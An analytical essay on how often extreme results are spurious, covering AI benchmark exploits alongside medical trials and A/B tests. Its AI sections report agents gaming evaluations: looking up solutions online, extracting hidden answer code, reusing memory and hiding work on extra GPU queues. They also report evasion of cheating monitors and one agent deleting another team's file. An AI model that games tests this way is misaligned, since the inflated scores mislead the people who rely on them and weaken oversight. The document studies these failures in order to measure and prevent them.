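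The team that runs Terminal-Bench distinguishes two kinds of exploit. It uses "cheating" for cases where submitters alter the benchmark to their advantage or give their agent information about particular tasks. It uses "reward hacking" for cases where the model itself finds a loophole, most often by finding a solution on the internet. Cheating inflates the score of one product, whichever model it runs on. A model that looks up answers may do so in any harness with internet access, and so inflate several entries at once.

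The first of two problems with OB-1, an agent from OpenBlock Labs, came in September 2025, when it appeared to have taken first place on the original version of Terminal-Bench. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that OpenBlock had set a 30-minute limit for every task, which gave the agent more time than the official limits on 75 tasks, less on three, and the same on two. OpenBlock said it had not known this was against the rules, and the Terminal-Bench team believed it. The team replaced the score with a footnote and asked for a new submission. OB-1 took first place again under the correct limits, so the error did not mean that the agent was undeserving.

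In the second case, OB-1 was first on Terminal-Bench 2 on 13 March 2026. That day, *How to Achieve #1 on Terminal Bench* (Monk Z, 2026), written by a rival developer, reported that OB-1's software contained 48 stored solutions, enough for just over half of the tasks. The Terminal-Bench team removed the entry, and OpenBlock apologised publicly.

The team also removed Pilot, an agent from QuantFlow, because its setup had included the test files for each task. QuantFlow said it had included them by accident while adapting its own testing code for the submission, and the team invited it to resubmit. Even if this was accidental, the score was not a valid measure of Pilot's ability, because the agent had access to the tests.

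ForgeCode is harder to classify. Its agent begins each task by writing itself a file of notes, and in several attempts it had downloaded the solution and put it in the notes. The Terminal-Bench team lists this under cheating but applied the penalty for reward hacking, which is to rescore the affected attempts to zero. ForgeCode's developers attribute their results to engineering. In March 2026 they put the score at 78.4% and credited fixes for seven kinds of failure, which they said also worked with other models. Their account, *Benchmarks Don't Matter — Until They Do (Part 1)*, now carries a banner that claims first place with 81.8%. Engineering may well explain most of the score, because the agent could have improved in these ways and still have looked up some answers.

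### One model, 11 hours or 270

Some measurements of AI agents have no upper limit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a ten-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, though it may finish them much faster.

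According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR's test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR estimates how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the rate reaches 50%.

In June 2026 METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

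| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the test's reliable range |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, even though the model and its attempts are the same. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks and 45% of 16-hour tasks, and that each doubling of task length divides its odds of success by the same factor. Its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, is then about 13 hours. If cheating raises its success rate on the 16-hour tasks by 30 points, to 75%, the curve flattens and the time horizon becomes 256 hours, about 20 times as long. Because 256 hours is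 16 times the length of the longest task, nobody has observed the model near that length.

METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure probably understates what Sol can do, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly. But any cheating that METR missed still counts as success, which raises the estimate. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

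METR therefore relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on results from other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared. This evidence persuaded METR that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. An estimate of 11.3 hours fits this conclusion. Transformer puts that estimate roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR's reasoning resembles the odds formula because it gave little weight to a figure far above the trend, knowing that a fault could have produced it.

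OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Faulty tests can also hide ability

A faulty evaluator can make scores too low as well as too high. Buchanan and colleagues checked all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 for defects. AI agents gathered evidence and proposed repairs, which the benchmark's maintainers then reviewed. They found 28 defective tasks, or 31%, even though people and AI models had reviewed the benchmark and tested it for exploits before its release.

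In 16 of the 28 tasks, the tests did not match the instructions. One test, for example, required a database file to remain byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions did not mention. Twelve tasks had broken because software or web content they relied on had changed since the release, and eight had problems such as too little memory or time. Some tasks had more than one defect.

The repaired tasks became Terminal-Bench 2.1. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 combinations of model and harness on both versions, and scores rose by up to 12 points. The average success rate on the 28 repaired tasks rose from about 35% to 48%. It rose on 17 tasks, fell on 10 and stayed the same on one, and the total rise was about eight times the total fall. On five tasks it rose from 15% or less to more than 50%, mostly because the old tests had rejected valid solutions.

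Most of the drops are small enough to be due to chance. The largest, from 53% to 37%, occurred because the old version of that task had nothing to compare the answer with, so it gave credit for output that the repaired test rejects. But across this set of tasks, defects lowered measured ability far more than they raised it.

The repairs barely changed the ranking. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order, and no combination moved more than three places. Stronger agents gained somewhat more than weak ones, and the two weakest lost ground, probably because 19 of the repaired tasks were hard ones that weak agents seldom solve. Three places is still a lot near the top, where a point or two separates the entries, and Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's own harness moved up by that much.

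None of this shows that the disputed entries are valid. Buchanan and colleagues ran the 19 combinations themselves, using standard harnesses, and a defective test affects such runs about equally. Stored solutions, however, raise only the score of the entry that contains them. The stable ranking therefore suggests that shared defects have little effect on which entry comes first, but it doesn't show how much effect exploits have.

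Time limits, the issue in OB-1's first case, can matter more than the defects. More than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ran out of time. Under the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's own harness than in the benchmark's standard one, and the gap closed when Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long. A company with slow software could therefore gain more by quietly extending the limits than by using a better model.

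Defects are also common in benchmarks other than Terminal-Bench. Buchanan and colleagues also used their method on 34 tasks picked at random from Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 other benchmarks. The method flagged 14 tasks. Reviewers checked all 34 by hand, confirmed defects in 12 of the flagged tasks, and found other defects that the method had missed.

### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

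How often exploits turn up also depends on the model doing the searching. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test, covering 20 models, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 private scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the full range, including rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

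If these rates stood in for *b*, the overall share of spurious gains, the odds that a gain was spurious, before considering its size, would be about 200 times higher for Gemini 3.8 Flash than for GPT-6.2 Astra. The rates are only a rough substitute for *b*, partly because Gray Swan also counts behaviour that wouldn't inflate a score. In one run, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. The scenarios may also offer more or fewer chances to cheat than a real benchmark does. Small differences between models mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Such uncertainty couldn't explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

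If stronger models cheated more, exploits would gather at the top of leaderboards even if nobody built them into a harness. The evidence is mixed. In a study described by NIST, the US standards agency, researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic tested agents on impossible versions of common benchmarks, which an agent can pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more. But in Gray Swan's tests, the seven lowest cheating rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less often than the earlier Claude Opus 5, whose rate was 14.1%.

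Developers may have trained the newer models to cheat less, in which case their high scores deserve more trust. But METR said it could become more worried about a future model that showed much less cheating than Sol, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour.

### How hard the auditors look

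Audits of the same benchmark can find rates of cheating that differ by a factor of a hundred. One example is Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) reports that earlier audits by NIST and the Meerkat study found cheating in 0.3% of NIST's logs and 3.4% of successful runs, respectively. Kouremetis tested 22 models on 23 tasks under three different prompts and audited each of the 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, and only one model never cheated. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating.

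Kouremetis concludes that the earlier audits greatly underestimated the problem. That may be right, but the figures are not quite comparable, because NIST's rate is a share of all its logs, including failures, and NIST tested different models. In NIST's tests, GPT-5 found solutions online three times and o3 once, while the other models, several of them older, never did. The wording of the prompt also makes a large difference. When Kouremetis explicitly prohibited cheating and threatened automatic failure, the share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more.

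Nobody has a fully reliable way to detect cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an AI model to read the record of each run and treats the cheating rates it finds as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss cases. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) considers human inspection and AI judges potentially unreliable, and instead plants loopholes in Terminal-Bench tasks, like those in the Wordle experiment. Another approach is to remove the opportunity to cheat and measure how far the score falls. NIST reports that performance fell by about 15% when the company Scale AI blocked access to a website that hosted many benchmark answers.

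Uneven scrutiny is a bigger problem than missed cases for the claim that the share of entries involving cheating rises with rank. If auditors missed the same proportion of cheating at every rank, the comparison between the top and the rest would still hold. But rivals have far more reason to examine the software in first place than the software in twentieth. Suppose 10% of entries at every rank involve cheating, and auditors catch 90% of cases near the top but only 20% elsewhere. They would report cheating in 9% of the top entries and 2% of the others, so the share would seem to rise with rank even though it is constant.

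The top three entries on Terminal-Bench 2 are therefore good evidence that first place on a leaderboard can be spurious, but weaker evidence that high places are spurious more often than low ones. The Terminal-Bench team now plans to run an AI judge over every passing attempt in every submission. If the team publishes the results for all entries, anyone could compare cheating rates at the top and bottom of the leaderboard, at least for the kinds of cheating the judge can recognise.

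## Surveys of medical trials and online experiments

Rivals look hardest at the top entries on a leaderboard, so cheating can seem more common among them than it is. Large collections of medical trials and online experiments make this bias easier to avoid, because a researcher can select every result above a chosen size and check what later happened to it.

### Very large effects in medicine

In medicine, the record to beat is usually a placebo or the current best treatment, and the evaluator is a clinical trial. *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions* (Pereira, Horwitz and Ioannidis, 2012) searched the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a collection of reviews that pool trials of the same treatment. The search covered 85,002 topics, each comparing two treatments on one outcome. The topics included 228,220 trials, according to the Los Angeles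 Times' *Striking study results, little reliability* (2012).

In the survey, an effect counted as very large if it was statistically significant and had an odds ratio of at least 5. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the odds ratio is the odds in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group. For example, if 20% of patients recover on a placebo, their odds of recovery are 0.25. With an odds ratio of 5, the treated patients' odds are 1.25, so about 56% of them recover.

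Pereira and colleagues then compared each very large effect with the pooled result of all the trials on its topic:

| | Very large effect in the first trial | Very large effect only in a later trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all topics | 9.7% | 6.1% |
| Median odds ratio in that trial | 11.88 | 10.02 |
| Median odds ratio after pooling | 4.20 | 2.60 |
| Share of effects that shrank | 90% | 98% |

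The effects in the right-hand column were bound to shrink more, because the first trial on each of those topics had not found a very large effect. The true shrinkage is probably larger than either column shows, because the pooled result includes the extreme trial.

In the median first trial, only 18 patients had the outcome being studied. If the outcome is rare and the two groups are the same size, those 18 cases must split at least 14 to 4, a ratio of 3.5, for the difference to be statistically significant. A treatment that truly doubles the rate will produce such a split in about 23% of trials this small, and all of those trials will overstate the effect because they will show a ratio of at least 3.5.

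Only 3.6% of the topics with a very large effect in the first trial concerned deaths, compared with 11.6% of the topics without any very large effect. Laboratory measurements were about three times as common among the very large effects. A drug may change a blood test result much more than it changes survival, so some of these effects could be genuine and still matter little to patients.

### Shrinking and vanishing

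Accounts of this survey sometimes treat an effect that shrank as one that vanished. Williams, in *Studies reporting 'very large' effects of new medical interventions frequently wrong*, a Stanford University news article, writes that the very large effect disappeared in more than 90% of cases. This is correct only in that the effect was no longer very large. If 20% of patients recover on a placebo, the median first trial in the table implies that 75% recover on the treatment, and the median pooled result implies 51%. A treatment that raises recovery from 20% to 51% is still excellent. Ioannidis told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that the effects had become much smaller but had not necessarily gone away.

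Few effects stayed very large, however. Pereira and colleagues examined 500 randomly chosen topics with a very large effect and found that 46 (9.2%) kept an odds ratio of at least 5 with a p-value below 0.001 after pooling. None of the 46 concerned deaths. In the entire database, they found only one treatment with a large, well-supported survival benefit. That treatment, extracorporeal oxygenation for newborns with severe respiratory failure, uses a machine to add oxygen to the blood outside the body.

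The database also leaves out some of medicine's largest genuine gains. Williams reports Ioannidis's example of resuscitation. Someone will always try to resuscitate a person who collapses in the street, so nobody runs a randomised trial of it.

Finding out how many very large effects vanish requires comparing them with separate, larger trials. *Very large treatment effects in randomised trials as an empirical marker* (Nagendran, Pereira and colleagues, 2016) did this using the same edition of the database. To qualify, a topic needed an outcome whose chance differed at least fivefold between the groups, which is usually stricter than an odds ratio of 5. It also needed a later trial in which at least 200 patients had the outcome and at least 200 did not. Only 44 of the 85,002 topics qualified.

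The effect was weaker in 43 of the 44 later trials, and 19 of the 44 (43%) found no significant effect in the same direction. This is the closest medicine has to an estimate of how often the largest gains are spurious, but it is approximate. A trial with a few hundred cases can miss a small benefit, so some of the 19 effects may have been real, and some of the 25 confirmed effects may have mostly vanished. The 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 58%, so it is unclear whether most of the largest gains here were spurious.

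The p-value of the original trial predicted whether a later trial would confirm the effect much better than the size of the effect did. Later trials confirmed 19 of the 21 effects with an original p-value below 0.001, but only 6 of the other 23 (26%). All 44 effects were very large, so size alone could not have separated the two groups.

The survey doesn't test whether larger effects fail more often, because it has no failure rate for modest effects that large trials followed up in the same way. The 44 topics may also be unusual, since doctors have little reason to run a large trial of a treatment that everyone already accepts or has abandoned.

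### Small trials of COVID-19 treatments

Small trials also exaggerate ordinary effects, though by much less. *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) covers 25 meta-analyses, which pool trials of the same question. It classes 46 of their 221 trials as large, with a median of 1,374 participants, and the other 175 as small, with a median of 126.

For each meta-analysis, they divided the small trials' pooled odds ratio by the large trials'. An odds ratio below 1 meant the treatment helped, so a quotient below 1 means the small trials were more favourable. The average quotient was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 0.95). If a treatment did nothing and 10% of patients died with or without it, a bias of this size would make the death rate on the treatment look like 8.6%.

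The average hides large differences between treatments. The figures below are estimated effects on deaths, and a figure below 1 favours the treatment:

| Treatment | Large trials | Small trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corticosteroids | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| JAK inhibitors (drugs that dampen the immune response) | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Colchicine (a gout drug) | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Plasma from recovered patients | 0.99 | 0.78 |
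| Anakinra (an arthritis drug) | 0.47 | 1.08 |

In the small trials, colchicine looked better than corticosteroids, but in the large trials corticosteroids saved lives and colchicine made no difference. Small trials can also understate a benefit. The small trials of anakinra found none, whereas the one large trial found that it roughly halved deaths, although that trial had just 594 participants.

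Luck alone wouldn't produce an average bias, because the unlucky trials would offset the lucky ones. Kim and colleagues point to publication bias, since journals may reject small trials that find no significant difference. This is probably not the whole explanation, because only 15 of the 175 published small trials found a significant difference. The small trials also tended to have weaker methods.

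The bias seems to be worst in the earliest trials. When Kim and colleagues excluded small trials published after the year of the first large one, the ratio fell from 0.85 to 0.81. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (Kastrati, Raeisi-Dehkordi and colleagues, 2024) compared 82 trials of more than 10,000 participants each with smaller trials. The results agreed fairly well overall, but smaller trials published before the very large trial had more favourable results.

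A ratio of 0.85 means the small COVID-19 trials overstated the benefit by a factor of about 1.2. In Pereira and colleagues' survey, the median odds ratio in first trials was 2.8 times the pooled one. The difference supports the shrinkage claim, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because Pereira and colleagues picked trials for their significant and extreme results, whereas Kim and colleagues included every small trial in their meta-analyses.

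### Extreme results in online experiments

An A/B test randomly assigns visitors to one of two versions of a web page and compares how the two groups behave. Kohavi writes that he often invoked Twyman's law when colleagues at Microsoft and Airbnb presented extreme results, and that "probably 9 out of 10 times" they found a fault that invalidated the result.

Kohavi's estimate comes from memory rather than a dataset. It covers only the results he chose to challenge, and he doesn't say how extreme they were. A determined search might also turn up faults in tests with ordinary results. Even so, his estimate is far above the usual rate of false results. *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, which analyses 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform, estimates that 18% to 25% of results significant at the usual 5% level are false. That range covers only errors due to chance, while Kohavi's estimate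 covers faults of any kind, so the gap between them suggests that more extreme results are wrong more often but doesn't measure the increase.

Some extreme results are real. *Getting the Most Out of A/B and Other Controlled Tests* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) describes a new way of displaying ad headlines on Microsoft's search engine Bing. Managers had considered the change a low priority, but when an engineer finally tested it, the result set off an automatic alert for figures that seem too good to be true. The change raised revenue by 12%, according to *A Worthless Headline*.

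### The 337% improvement

The web page whose new design seemed to raise conversions by 337% (12 of 75 visitors against 3 of 82) shows how much depends on what one expects of genuine gains. Kohavi and colleagues first asked how many visitors such a test would need. A standard approximation for each version of the page is

n = 16σ² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest change worth detecting, and σ² is the variance of the outcome, which is p(1 − p) for a conversion rate *p*. This *n* gives an 80% chance of detecting a change of size δ. For a conversion rate of 3.7% and a 10% relative improvement, δ is 0.37 percentage points and *n* is about 41,600. The test had about 80 visitors per version, so its power, the chance of detecting such an improvement, was about 3%.

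The earlier calculation that 63% of such improvements would be false depends on this statistical power and on a third of ideas working. If only a tenth work, as Kohavi and colleagues report for Booking.com and Netflix, 88% would be false.

In a comment on the paper's public copy, Borun Chowdhury objected that the 3% power figure assumes an improvement of only 10%. If the new design had raised conversions by 337%, about 36 visitors per version would have been enough, so the test would have had plenty of power. Kohavi replied that experimenters have to choose the expected improvement before the test, and that improvements above 5% are rare.

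The objection's arithmetic is right, but whether the result was luck depends on how often a new design more than quadruples conversions. Kohavi and colleagues report that they had never seen an improvement near this size in tens of thousands of tests at four companies. If such designs are that rare, luck is the better explanation, even though the test could have detected a real improvement of this size.

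### Retesting a 55% improvement

Nobody seems to have retested the 337% page, but *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports retests of a similar claim. A 2023 article in the *Journal of Consumer Research* had reported that rounded buttons received 55% more clicks than square ones, based on 919 visits to a start-up's website. The retests compared the two shapes on three other websites, with more than seven million users in total. Rounded buttons received 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73% more clicks, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

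The start-up's site no longer exists, so an exact repeat was impossible, and rounded buttons may have worked better there. It's hard to believe they worked about 260 times better, the ratio of 55% to the retests' combined estimate of 0.21%. Before the first results came in, 87 people with experience of such tests had predicted the effect. Their median guess was 0.1% and their highest was 8.2%.

The same paper describes an extreme result caused by a bug rather than chance. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, tested rounded corners on its box asking for donations and measured an effect of −15%. Staff found this implausibly large and consulted a statistician, who noticed that the two groups were unequal in size. The bug had at times raised the rounded-corner group's share of the data from the intended 50% to as much as 100%.

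It can be hard to tell luck from a fault. Kohavi's article discusses another published test, in which a button reading "Watch a demo" received 75% more clicks than one reading "Get Started". He cites a p-value of 0.02 and suspects luck. But the published click rates were 1.59% of 22,129 visitors and 0.91% of 22,208, or about 352 clicks against 202. Luck would produce a gap that wide less than once in a billion tests, so if the published counts are right, the gain is either genuine or the result of a fault. Kohavi also noticed that the company's site was still showing the old button, which suggests that the company doubted the result.

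### Heavy tails at Bing

A study of Bing comes to a very different conclusion about extreme results. In *A/B Testing*, later published as *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) analysed about 1,500 experiments averaging nearly 20 million users each. Their main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they wanted.

Most of the changes did almost nothing. Half of the measured effects lay within a band 0.036% wide, but the largest gain was 1.525%, 24 standard deviations above the average. Bing's staff value a 1% improvement at hundreds of millions of dollars.

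Azevedo and colleagues separated true effects from luck by assuming that each measured effect was a true effect plus a random error drawn from a bell curve of known width, then finding the distribution of true effects that best fitted the data. In its tail, doubling the size of a gain makes it only about 2.2 times rarer. In the Lomax distribution, the heavy-tailed example used earlier for the odds of a fault, doubling a very large gain makes it about 2.8 times rarer, so genuine gains at Bing have an even heavier tail. Two measures of long-term use had much lighter tails, so the heaviness of the tail can vary even within one set of experiments.

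Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, worked out what these tails mean for a single result. In a typical Bing experiment, the error has a standard deviation (the standard error) of about 0.022%. The table compares the best estimate of the true gain under their heavy-tailed distribution with the estimate under a bell curve that roughly matches the mean and variance of the Bing data:

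| Measured gain | Best estimate, heavy-tailed true effects | Best estimate, bell-shaped true effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.054% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 0.081% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| 0.5% | 0.498% | 0.2% |

If true gains have a heavy-tailed distribution, modest results should shrink far more than outliers. The smallest of these gains loses about four fifths of its size, and the largest loses less than a hundredth. This contradicts the shrinkage claim, at least when normally distributed noise is the only source of error.

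According to a later version of the paper, quoted in the newsletter *The inequality of A/B testing*, the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of Bing's past gains. Dismissing the largest results on principle would therefore lose most of the value of running the experiments.

### Why the surveys disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "extreme". A medical effect or an improvement in conversions can be extreme because it is far larger than usual, or because it is many standard errors from zero, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. The 337% improvement is only about 2.6 standard errors from zero, while a 0.5% gain at Bing is about 22.

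Nagendran and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Later trials confirmed nearly all of the very large effects with a p-value below 0.001, which means they were at least 3.3 standard errors from zero, but failed to confirm most of the other very large effects.

But this explains only the part of the disagreement that comes from luck. Azevedo and colleagues' model assumes bell-shaped errors, so it does not account for bugs, which can produce gains hundreds of standard errors from zero. They acknowledge that experimental faults are common at Bing and that a few large ones could make light-tailed effects look heavy-tailed.

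They therefore removed suspect experiments before fitting the model. They discarded any with signs of faulty data, such as missing measurements or groups of the wrong size. They also dropped those that had lasted less than a week or more than four weeks, or had fewer than a million users. This left 1,505 experiments, and removing others with engineering or design problems left 1,466.

The advice to believe outliers applies to results that have passed an audit, while Kohavi's nine-in-ten figure refers to results before an audit, so both can be true. Under the distribution in the 2019 paper, about one idea in 2,300 truly improves Bing's main measure by more than 0.5%. If faults had produced gains of that size in just four of every thousand experiments, about nine in ten such gains would have been spurious before the clean-up. Kohavi and Azevedo's team aren't really on opposing sides. Alex Deng,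 who worked on experiments at Microsoft, co-wrote both the Bing study and the paper on the 337% improvement.

By the same arithmetic, if even one experiment in a thousand still contained, after the clean-up, a hidden fault that produced a gain above 0.5%, faults would account for about 70% of the gains that large. The tail estimate also depends on a few extreme experiments, so a handful of missed bugs could have made the tail look too heavy. The 2019 paper does cite evidence of heavy tails at Facebook and eBay as well, but hidden faults could affect those results in the same way.

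Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying their results to newer products or to other kinds of trial. The experiments they discarded might be more widely useful. Someone at Microsoft could sort all the experiments by measured gain, including the faulty ones, and calculate what share was faulty at each size. This would directly test the claim that larger gains are more often faulty.

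## Case reports from machine learning

Surveys of trials and experiments can count failures but seldom explain them. Some failures in machine learning are unusually well explained, because researchers often publish their code and anyone can rerun it.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that rewrites PyTorch operations in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming its graphics chips. Language models translated each operation, and an evolutionary search then made the translation faster. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 problems. The median speedup was 1.52 times on those 186 problems and 1.34 times on all 250. A few operations ran at least 50 times faster. Publicity focused on speedups like these, as in Halfacree's *Sakana AI Claims Its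 "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

One kernel seemed to be 150 times faster than PyTorch, but it was about three times slower once it had to do the whole calculation. The evaluator had computed the correct answer with PyTorch and then released the memory that held it. When the kernel allocated memory for its output, it received that same memory, which still held the answer, so it could skip work and pass. *KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to its benchmark, lists this among the common exploits.

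Outsiders found the fault almost at once. Clark, in *Import AI 401*, a newsletter on AI research, credits a Twitter user who looked through some of the kernels. Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company's o3-mini model found the bug in 11 seconds. By 24 February, four days after the date on the paper, Sakana had admitted the problem and apologised. According to Halfacree, Sakana had already thrown out some early results because the system had reused the output of a PyTorch run. Its engineers therefore knew about this kind of exploit but still missed other instances.

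In September 2025 the company published a revised paper under a new title, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran a newer version of the system on the 200 KernelBench problems that are not complete networks. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they left out the problems they considered flawed.

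They left out 88 problems. If both figures are plain averages, the average speedup on those 88 was about 5.2 times. They excluded 74 of them at least partly because the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged the PyTorch code as doing unnecessary work. Most of the others had outputs that barely varied, so a program could pass without computing much.

The paper prints two of the suspect kernels. One, with a 124-fold speedup, ends in a softmax over a single number. Softmax outputs add up to 1, so a single number always gives 1, and the kernel just writes the resulting constant. The other, with a 51-fold speedup, multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere off its diagonal. If both come from the same run, as seems likely, they alone raised the average speedup over 200 problems by 0.86, about half of the drop from 3.13 to 1.49.

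Lange and colleagues call such speedups fake, which is debatable for the diagonal matrix. The PyTorch version fills in all the zeros and does the full multiplication. If the diagonal matrix has N rows and the other matrix has M columns, that takes about N²M multiplications, whereas scaling each row by one number takes NM. The kernel gives the right answer for any input and is 51 times faster than the code it replaced, but the comparison is unfair because a competent programmer would not have written that code.

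On a stricter benchmark that the team built for the revised paper, the best speedup was 2.5 times. Some of these kernels lost their advantage on input sizes they had not been tuned for. The results roughly match what Sakana's chief executive predicted soon after the scandal. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which summarises a Nikkei Asia report, quotes him as expecting gains "closer to the 10% to 100% level".

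The revised paper does not rescore the kernels from February, so it gives no corrected value for the original median of 1.52. That median may have been close to correct, because a few fake results barely change a median, however large they are. But it covers only the problems on which the system at least matched PyTorch, so it could hardly have been below 1.

Other researchers still treat the fastest of the original kernels with caution. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its own kernels with Sakana's public archive of about 30,000. For each of 59 problems, it screened the fastest archived kernel and moved to the next fastest whenever one failed.

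### CUDA-L1 and the second queue

Five months after Sakana's announcement, the DeepReinforce team made a larger claim on the same benchmark. It had trained a language model, CUDA-L1, by reinforcement learning, with the speed of the model's programs as the reward. The first version of the paper, in July 2025, reported an average speedup of 17.7 times across all 250 problems and a peak of 449. A later version of *CUDA-L1* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 3.12, a median of 1.42 and a peak of 120.

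The fault was in KernelBench's timer, which measured only the chip's main queue of instructions. The model learned to create extra queues and put the work there, and 82 of the 250 programs in the team's first set of results did this. Li and colleagues describe the resulting 18-fold speedup as entirely artificial and warn that finding such exploits often takes careful human inspection. They had tested each program on 1,000 random inputs because they considered the five used in earlier work too few, but the extra inputs only made the check on the programs' answers stricter and did not check the timing.

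The average gain over PyTorch fell from 1,670% to 212%, a drop of about seven eighths. The corrected average speedup of 3.12 still depends heavily on a few programs. The peak speedup of 120 and a speedup of 64 on another problem together contribute 0.73 of it.

The 64-fold speedup is on the same diagonal-matrix problem that Sakana's team excluded as flawed. Li and colleagues present the speedup on the first page of their paper as an example of what the model can do. Both teams describe the mathematics correctly, but they disagree about whether KernelBench should reward a program for avoiding wasteful computation in the baseline.

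The model's solution to this problem is one line of PyTorch with no custom CUDA. The Stanford lab counts passing without a real CUDA kernel as an exploit, because the benchmark is meant to test whether models can write one. By that standard, the 64-fold speedup is spurious, even though the program is correct and does run faster.

### Two cases from 2023

Two older cases involved much weaker models but show faults that can occur in any evaluation. *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*, posted in June 2023, used 4,550 questions from the courses MIT requires for degrees in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. It reported that GPT-3.5 solved a third of them and that GPT-4, with the right prompting, scored 100% on a test set of questions without images.

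Within days, three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow (2023), published a rebuttal titled *No, GPT4 Can't Ace MIT*. They had found three faults:

- GPT-4 graded its own answers with the official solution in front of it, and the software tried one prompt after another until the grader accepted an answer.
- The prompts included solved examples, and some of these were nearly identical to the question being tested.
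- About 4% of the questions were impossible to answer, for example because they referred to information that was missing.

The first fault is worse than the retrying that Stroebl and colleagues analysed, because the grader checks each guess against the correct answer. On a multiple-choice question with four options, four different guesses guarantee a pass. The third fault made the score itself suspicious, since nobody can honestly get 100% on a test that includes unanswerable questions.

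The students then put the questions to GPT-4 without examples or retries and graded the answers by hand. About 58% of the first 96 were correct, which was still a considerable result for 2023 and well above GPT-3.5's score. The paper was withdrawn, but the stated reason was a lack of permission to release the data.

A month later, many people were sharing a paper in which a file compressor appeared to beat BERT, a widely used language model. In *"Low-Resource" Text Classification*, Jiang and colleagues (2023) sorted texts into categories with gzip, a program that shrinks files by replacing repeated passages with short references. If two texts have a lot in common, compressing them together takes hardly more space than compressing one of them. With C(x) as the compressed size of text x, the distance between two texts is

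[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

To classify a new text, the program finds the closest texts in the training data and copies their category. The method needs no training, yet Jiang and colleagues reported that it outperformed BERT on several datasets, mostly in languages with little training data.

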